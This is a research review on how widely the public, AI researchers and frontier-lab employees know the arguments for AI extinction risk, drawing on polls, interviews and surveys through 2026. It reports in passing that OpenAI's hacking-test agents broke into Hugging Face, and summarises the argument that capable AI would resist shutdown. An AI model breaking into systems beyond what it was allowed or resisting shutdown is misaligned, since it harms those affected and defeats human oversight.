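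People who say they know more about AI tend to be more worried about it. In the late 2024 poll, 49 per cent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, against 36 per cent overall. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that half of self-described experts were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. This matters because people who could do safety research are more likely to be in the well-informed group. But age may explain part of the difference, since younger people also claim to know more about AI, and in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry about extinction by AI. General education seems to make little difference. Rethink Priorities found no clear sign that British graduates were more likely than other people to name AI.

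### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. Besides the 9 per cent in Britain, Rethink Priorities cites an early Observatory survey in which 11 per cent of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted. Neither figure is recent enough to show whether awareness in those two countries has risen as it has in the United States.

Politico's September 2026 poll covered 12,407 people in six countries. In *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, the Russian news site 72news.ru reports that the share who see a risk to humanity from AI is 50.8 per cent in Britain, 50.2 in Canada, 48.3 in France, 47.7 in the United States and 45.1 in Germany. This looks like a mistake, because the American figure matches the 48 per cent who wanted to pause AI development, not the 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. If the figures do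 measure support for a pause, Americans are not unusual in wanting one, but the figures don't show what people in the other countries think about extinction.

In early November 2026, the magazine Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59 per cent called them justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 calling the fears justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30. Americans showed the opposite age pattern in 2023, but the Russian survey came three years later and asked about control, not extinction.

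A survey of nine European countries, summarised by Social Europe, found that people use AI, see its benefits and would rather regulate it than ban it. People can want rules for AI without having a view on extinction, so this too is weak evidence about how widely the argument is known.

### What may have moved awareness

The Observatory's surveys are too far apart to match each rise in its figures to a particular news event. The first took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so there is no figure from before the release. By April 2023 people had used ChatGPT for months and had also read about an open letter, signed by more than a thousand technology leaders, that called for a six-month pause on training the largest systems. Either could explain the 5-point rise, which is only slightly too large to put down to chance.

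The nearest thing to a test of publicity's effect comes from the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. Rethink Priorities asked people about daily worry in April and again in June, a few days after the statement appeared. The share who worried at most a little fell from 72 to 68 per cent. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. So the statement and the coverage around it had at most a small effect on worry in those few days. They may have made more people aware of the risk without worrying them, but the Observatory's figure rose only from 12 to 15 per cent over the following year.

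In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case to a general audience. Nobody has shown that the book changed what the wider public knows. The Observatory recorded a 9-point rise between April 2024 and December 2025, but the book was out for only the last few months of that period. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book, but people who attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

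The most recent possible cause is what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and newspapers covered this and similar incidents heavily. The Observatory suggests that these events and faster progress in AI raised awareness, but presents this as a personal feeling. There was no survey between December and about August, so the whole 10-point rise could have happened before July.

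Quinnipiac University polling offers slight evidence against a broad shift that summer. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, before the incidents, and was 53 per cent in late September, after them. The incidents could still have affected what people know about extinction, since someone can learn of a distant danger without expecting more harm in daily life.

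Politico's poll may have reached people when they were unusually anxious about AI, because it followed a series of public warnings in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles, his thread went viral, and a former colleague then said publicly that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the poll began the next day. The poll can't show how much opinion had changed, and the Observatory's last survey was too early to help. An unprompted survey from late 2026, with the same wording as before, would be more useful than another prompted poll.

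### Whether talk of extinction puts people off

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. The lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants people to demand stronger AI policy. They accept that the risk is real, but say that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement and that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the international summit at Bletchley Park.

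They blame human psychology. People minimise or dismiss reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unreal. And they engage most readily with things that affect their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. By contrast, searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager who killed himself following conversations with a chatbot, which any parent could imagine happening.

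In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The abstract's claim that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is too strong. In the detailed results, it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second-worst in most other groups.

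This is reasonable evidence that jobs are a better subject than extinction for a campaigner who has one minute of a stranger's attention and wants a signature. Extinction messages may still work, because the method only ranks the 18 messages against one another and doesn't measure whether any of them would move people. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything. Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the score for mental health.

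The Existential Risk Observatory gives a different reason for continuing to warn the public. In its past studies, people who were aware of the risk often supported strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, as did some who were unaware. But awareness may not cause that support, and support has not obviously grown after years of warnings. In April 2023, YouGov found between 57 and 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the poll and the wording, and Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent. In September 2026, Politico found 48 per cent in favour of a pause. The later question was probably more demanding, so the lower figure doesn't prove that support has fallen.

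If the incidents of 2026 did raise awareness, that would support Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. AI agents breaking into a real company is a concrete example, unlike a thought experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to the fact that millions of viewers had lived through the bombing of cities and could picture what they saw.

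Their paper is about winning over large parts of the public, though, and a message that fails at that can still help recruit researchers. A message that bores or repels 999 people in a thousand but leads the other one to read more is useless for a petition and may be excellent for recruitment. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, but they treat its members as unusual and warn against expecting the same of everyone else. Recruiters, however, are looking for unusual people, and a test on a thousand ordinary Americans can't show how a capable mathematician or programmer would react.

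## What AI researchers know

AI researchers are obvious recruits for safety research because they already know how to build and study AI systems. In early 2022, about three-quarters of a sample of them had heard of AI safety, and fewer than half had heard of AI alignment. Those figures predate ChatGPT but are still the best on awareness in the profession.

The later result that only 21 per cent of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence comes from a mistake in an abstract. Another later result, that only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, measures how many rank it as their top concern, not how many know the arguments for it.

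### Who had heard of the subject in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, a page summarising the project, 92 of them came from a random selection of 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations.

Of the 97 people surveyed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. At least 35 per cent had heard of safety but not alignment. "AI safety" can also bring to mind self-driving cars, so what they had heard may have had nothing to do with extinction. "Alignment" is closer to the argument for existential risk, but people can recognise the word without knowing the argument, and some may know the argument by another name. With a sample of 97, the margin of error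 on the 41 per cent is about 10 percentage points either way.

Gates published eleven of the interviews that May in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). One reader commented that they were evidence that many AI researchers know the arguments well, and added that many of the researchers they had met had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most interviewees had not heard of alignment or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. The eleven transcripts included all five of the recommended researchers, who were generally senior and had thought about alignment more than most. If all five had heard of alignment, about 38 per cent of the 92 randomly chosen researchers had too. The reader may well have been right about the researchers they knew, but people already interested in AI safety probably meet unusually well-informed researchers.

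### What the researchers made of the arguments

Gates put two arguments to the researchers and asked what they thought. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was a version of instrumental convergence, that such systems will have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off or limits them. Opinion was divided on both. People who rejected the alignment argument commonly gave these reasons:

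- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so the danger is no worse than the one people already pose to each other.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Nobody will design an objective that leads to this.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

Researchers who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that designers would choose a training objective that gave the AI no incentive to avoid being shut down, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor it.

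Some of these objections address only part of the argument. Careful design of the objective would help with the agent that put a bucket over its head, but not obviously with the one that collected keys. Testing helps only if good behaviour in tests continues in deployment. But the researchers were replying to one-sentence versions of the argument in conversations of under an hour, so their objections don't show whether they could have answered the longer version.

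Twenty-two per cent had the more basic objection that humanity would never build AI as generally capable as people, usually because they did not see current progress leading to it. Seventy-five per cent said at some point that it would happen eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concluded that believing such systems will arrive is close to a prerequisite for worrying about them.

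In the same analysis, researchers who thought both arguments valid tended to be at higher-ranked universities and to have more well-cited papers than those who did not. The correlation with university rank had a strength of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates calls the analysis messy and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns could be due to chance. If this pattern is real, more successful researchers were easier to persuade, which would help recruitment if only exceptional people can do safety research.

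Gates also asked whether interviewees would work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered (24 per cent) were potentially interested. However, Gates was less likely to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never happen, so as not to frustrate them. If everyone without a recorded answer had said no, the share would have been 13 per cent. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested had other research priorities, wanted examples of the problem in current systems, or felt too far from the forefront to contribute. Gates suspects that many thought they were being asked whether they could fit in an alignment project close to their existing work, which is a much smaller commitment than changing careers.

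Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent, or about 12 people, said it led them to take some new action at work. Surprisingly, none of them had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. Perhaps the new actions were small, or perhaps the interest people express in an interview is a poor guide to what they do.

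Almost everyone answered the follow-up, so non-response can't explain these figures. But they were giving a yes-or-no answer to an email from Gates, who had interviewed them and admits to coming across as noticeably friendly, which may have encouraged polite answers. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed. A "lasting effect" could be a new worry about extinction or just a new word. During the interviews, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have. Their answers predicted who would later report a lasting effect, but their earlier views on the arguments did not.

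### How well they know the concepts

Field asked respondents about more than whether they recognized the ideas. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Field received 111 replies, probably in the summer of 2024, two years after Gates's interviews.

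The abstract's 21 per cent is really the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Readers can't work out the share who had heard of it, because the paper's results combine people who had never heard of a concept with those who had only heard the name.

The same slip appears in the paper's discussion, which gives 8 per cent as the share who had heard of coherent extrapolated volition, although at least 23 per cent had. The middle column in this table is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

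| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A person can understand the case for existential risk without having heard of this proposal.

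Two-thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, whereas only 41 per cent of Gates's interviewees had even heard of AI alignment. The safety researchers in Field's sample don't explain the difference, because the share among academics was slightly higher, at 70 per cent. Awareness probably rose between the two studies, as one would expect after ChatGPT and the extinction statement, but self-selection may explain some of the gap.

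People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Forty-three per cent of the same respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard the name, compared with 33 per cent who were unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Empirical risk minimization is the textbook term for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, and some of these respondents must have been doing it for years without calling it that. Similarly, some of the 63 per cent may already have met the idea of instrumental convergence.

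Field describes unfamiliarity as strongly correlated with lower concern, but the results don't support "strongly". The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement. A handful of safety researchers could have produced nearly all of that correlation. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them among the roughly 87 people who finished. They were also far less sceptical than the others. If they rated their familiarity two and a half points higher than everyone else did, on a scale from 0 to 4, that gap alone would give a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity and scepticism were unrelated among the other 80. A correlation also can't show whether learning the concepts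 makes researchers more concerned.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views, for example by wanting researchers to look after a risk that journalists exaggerate, but this means that agreeing researchers should be concerned is a fairly mild form of acceptance. "Catastrophic risks" also covers misuse by people, which is a danger whether or not AI systems ever have goals of their own.

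Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Another named the idea that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society. A third complained that people assume the warnings are only about language models. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the arguments in public debate keep experts from the technical literature. That seems plausible, but the published answers are a selection, so they don't show how common it is. Someone who complains about the film version may also know the serious arguments.

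The survey ended with a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random: an extract by Russell about alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They liked Russell's extract best. Concern rose slightly, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect.

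This is weak evidence that the arguments fail to persuade, because the experiment was big enough to detect only a large effect. About 22 people read each passage. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two passages would usually miss a difference of less than about one point on the five-point scale, and it would be surprising if five minutes of reading moved established researchers that far.

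### What worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger survey from University College London. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses, collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. About three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

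One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read all 3,718 answers and gave each up to three labels. The most common labels were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Alignment and control got 4.0 per cent and existential risk got 3.4 per cent.

This question is unprompted, so it measures respondents' priorities very well, but it hardly measures awareness. One respondent was not worried about a rogue superintelligence "like in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", but about how people use much less intelligent AI for their own benefit. That person had clearly heard of the risk, at least as films present it, and had decided that something else mattered more. The answer was labelled malicious use. A researcher who had never heard of existential risk could have expressed the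 same concern about how people use AI, and the answer would have received the same label.

Even as a measure of priority, the 3.4 per cent depends on how the researchers drew the categories. They used about 50, so no single worry could get a large share. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four labels about how people use AI and report that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one. Adding up the labels for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears gives up to 12 per cent, or less if many answers had more than one of these labels. Misuse is still well ahead, but by about two to one rather than the roughly seven to one in the headline figures.

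In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the labelling, writes that the survey "suggests not". Karanam describes the answers as more immediate and more concerned with society than one would expect from the headlines about extinction. That fairly describes what came to researchers' minds first, but the question allowed only one worry, so the answers can't show that researchers are unconcerned about others. Karanam also observes that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley, since about the same share of researchers used it in universities as in industry.

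Respondents' beliefs about what AI will be able to do made more difference than where they worked. Fifty-one per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Even among them, only 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. This fits Gates's finding that people who don't expect such systems rarely worry about them.

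### The dispute over how to ask

The best-known numbers on this subject come from AI Impacts, which has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues, asking them for probabilities and dates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists how many took part each time, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the forecasts. In the table, "human-level AI" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the year is the one by which researchers gave this an even chance of happening.

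| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an outcome like extinction | Human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same 5 per cent answer to it six years later. The newer question asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to that question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) to 18.3 per cent. People tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far. AI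 Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year and released them only in September 2026.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe at all. They say it treats researchers as though they had special access to the future, hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ, and gives them no chance to describe the problem in their own way. They also point out that the organisation asking focuses on existential risk.

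In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads its surveys, replied to earlier reports of the London survey. She mainly argues that her surveys reach a more representative group. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, offered payment and sent many reminders. The response rate was 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the London survey. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up.

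The comparison of response rates is a little unfair. Grace's 15 per cent for AI Impacts includes everyone who answered at least one question, while her 4 per cent for London includes only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues kept for analysis. They report 7.6 per cent, which includes everyone who started. If we count only people who finished, the rates are about 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5 per cent for London. AI Impacts still had a much higher rate in 2023, but its rate fell to 10 per cent the following year.

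A high response rate doesn't resolve a complaint about the question. Grace's answer to that complaint is that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to show that this is false. She agrees that the guesses are unreliable as forecasts. In the 2024 survey, for example, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098.

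The probabilities that researchers give may also not reflect firm beliefs. AI Impacts mentions an experiment by other researchers in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that the result would hold up, and argues that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right about the median respondent. But 87 per cent of the London respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in a one in ten chance of extinction or something similar. Either many researchers expect enormous benefits, or they don't fully believe the probabilities they give.

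The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Grace says that AI researchers seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction, and that it isn't clear how much of the probability they give is for literal extinction. Few researchers in the London survey put existential risk first, but the AI Impacts surveys show that few rule it out. In December 2024, 51 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

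In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which comes closer to measuring what they know. The five possible answers ran from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine". Only 10.3 per cent chose the latter, and Grace argues from this that safety researchers cannot have made up much of the sample. She also reports that people who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave a median risk of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

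This reduces the concern about bias, since people with no interest in the topic are unlikely to have taken part because of it. But it makes the 5 per cent harder to interpret, because some of the people who gave that figure were like Marta, the battery chemist, and said they had barely considered the matter before. The question about how much thought people had given the topic also doesn't identify the researchers who know the argument. It covers the social impacts of very capable machines, which include unemployment, and a person could think about unemployment for years without coming across instrumental convergence.

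### Researchers in China

These studies provide very little evidence about researchers in China, who make up a large part of the profession. About 8 per cent of the London respondents who gave a country, roughly 300 people, worked there. O'Donovan and colleagues ran the survey only in English and recruited people who had published in English, so they will have missed researchers who work mainly in Chinese.

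The AI Impacts survey of 2023 is weak evidence against the assumption that concern about AI risk is peculiar to the West, though it doesn't show how many researchers know the arguments. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as the average person to respond. Those who responded expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents and gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many of these people have probably moved to America or Europe since.

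### How old the figures are

More recent studies have asked what experts think of the risks rather than what they have heard about them. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds. The experts judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far below extinction. They expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information.

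*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, some of them from frontier AI companies, who disagreed about whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive growth. They had clearly thought about the question before, but the interviewers chose them because they are close to the work, so the interviews can't show how many of the tens of thousands of other people in the field have heard of it.

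The most recent poll is also one of the smallest. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. In the same poll, 22 per cent thought artificial general intelligence already existed, and only 4 per cent thought it was impossible. In Gates's interviews, 22 per cent had thought it would never happen. The two samples are not comparable in detail, but a difference this large suggests that the most common reason for dismissing the subject in 2022 has lost most of its support.

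Experts can still disagree widely about the risk. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent. Some respondents called the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

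The best figures on whether AI researchers have heard of alignment are more than four years old, and the best on whether they know the concepts are about two. If Gates's 41 per cent had held for all of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts could contact in 2023, nearly 12,000 would not have heard of alignment. Turner's complaint that much of the field was unaware of the problem was therefore about right for early 2022. The share who have heard of it today is almost certainly much higher, and could well be over 90 per cent. The share who could explain why a system might resist being switched off has probably grown more slowly, because a researcher can pick up the word "alignment" from a headline but has to read or talk to someone to learn the argument.

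## What people inside frontier labs know

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of their employees already have the skills and model access they would need to start safety research. The founders of at least three of these companies knew the arguments for existential risk before they started them, but that doesn't mean their employees do. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82 per cent of its employees at the later date had therefore joined within the previous 21 months.

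### What the founders knew

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. His 2008 doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines ended with a discussion of how dangerous they might be. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thanked Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts of the post. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, had publicly recommended the book the previous summer.

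Dario Amodei, who also read Altman's drafts, was one of the critics at MIRI's strategy meeting in October 2013. He debated these questions there with Yudkowsky in person, about seven years before he left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In 2016 he and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a widely cited paper on safety problems in machine learning. Both had encountered a more serious version of the argument than the one in films.

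Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The organisers checked work email addresses, so the signatures are almost certainly genuine. But a signature doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is, or what they would give up to prevent it. Someone could reasonably sign whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

Critics suspect that lab leaders talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Later in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the same three men of corporate lobbying. Commercial motives can't easily explain where the belief came from, because Legg and Altman wrote about the danger before either had an AI product to sell. They could explain how much a company talks about it now. But according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic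 Files Its S-1*, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. A company that used extinction to impress investors would presumably have discussed it at more length.

In 2017 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Musk may have been right, but Zuckerberg's disagreement alone doesn't show that.

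### Whether the arguments helped to create the labs

Some critics of the labs think that efforts to reach capable people made the danger worse. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to develop AI alone. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they worried about its approach to safety, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Each group took the danger seriously and concluded that it should build the technology itself because it would be more careful than others.

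In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing, since Yudkowsky wants AGI development to stop, but he had himself helped make the decision to start OpenAI.

Safety research has also made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others showed how to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They presented it as a way to convey goals that are hard to write down, which is part of the alignment problem. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

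It's hard to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the arguments about extinction. The image-recognition result that set off the current boom came from Hinton's group in Toronto in 2012, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither group was responding to those arguments, and once both advances existed, somebody would have built large language models eventually. OpenAI probably made this happen sooner, because it bet on very large models before most of its competitors did.

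This is a problem for the multiplication in the chain, which counts only the people who end up in safety research. In the invented example, 100 people tried to change jobs and 50 found safety positions. Suppose the other 50 took jobs making models more capable, because those were the jobs on offer. The chain would still count 50 new safety researchers, but the campaign would also have sped up the technology those researchers were trying to make safe.

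The labs argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who don't. Anthropic has made this case most explicitly, adding that safety researchers need to study the most capable models and that a leading company can influence competitors and governments in ways an outsider can't.

The reply assumes that the technology is coming anyway, which was much less obviously true in 2010 than it is now. Each new lab helped make it true for the next. The reply also assumes that a careful company will be able to act carefully when it matters. But in July 2026, Amodei and more than a thousand other lab employees signed a statement acknowledging that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept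 outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that a campaign once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had won over co-founders and chief scientists at the leading companies. Governments may well listen to such people more than to outside critics. So safety-minded founders may have helped to start a race that none of them can leave, but they may also be unusually well placed to negotiate an end to it. That influence would have to be very valuable to make up for any part they played in starting the race.

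### What the 2026 letter counts

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest public expression of concern by lab employees. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked only for the means to slow AI down later, although *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described them as urging the government to slow it down.

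The text does not contain the word "extinction". The closest passage warns that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

GitHub user akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on the first day and the number from each of the main companies. The table shows each company's number divided by the available headcounts. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, collected the LinkedIn figures that day, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The lower figure for OpenAI comes from Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

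| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (company filing, September) | 10.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (press report, March) | 7.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July) | 1.9% |

OpenAI's true share was probably between its two figures. LinkedIn counts anyone who names the company as their employer, which may include contractors and people who have left. The March figure is too low for July because OpenAI was planning to grow to about 8,000. Google's share is probably too high because its signatories came from across the company, including its cloud business, while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. Another 62 signatories worked at Meta, where most staff do not build AI models. The total later rose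 to nearly 1,400, according to Scripps News. If the new names came from the same companies in the same proportions, these shares would grow by less than a quarter.

About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the new statement, and a smaller share signed at the other companies. These figures are a very low minimum for awareness, since anyone who signed had surely heard that people worry about losing control of AI, and many who did not sign had heard it too. Altman and Hassabis are not among the senior names at the head of the list, although both signed the 2023 statement and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the new one.

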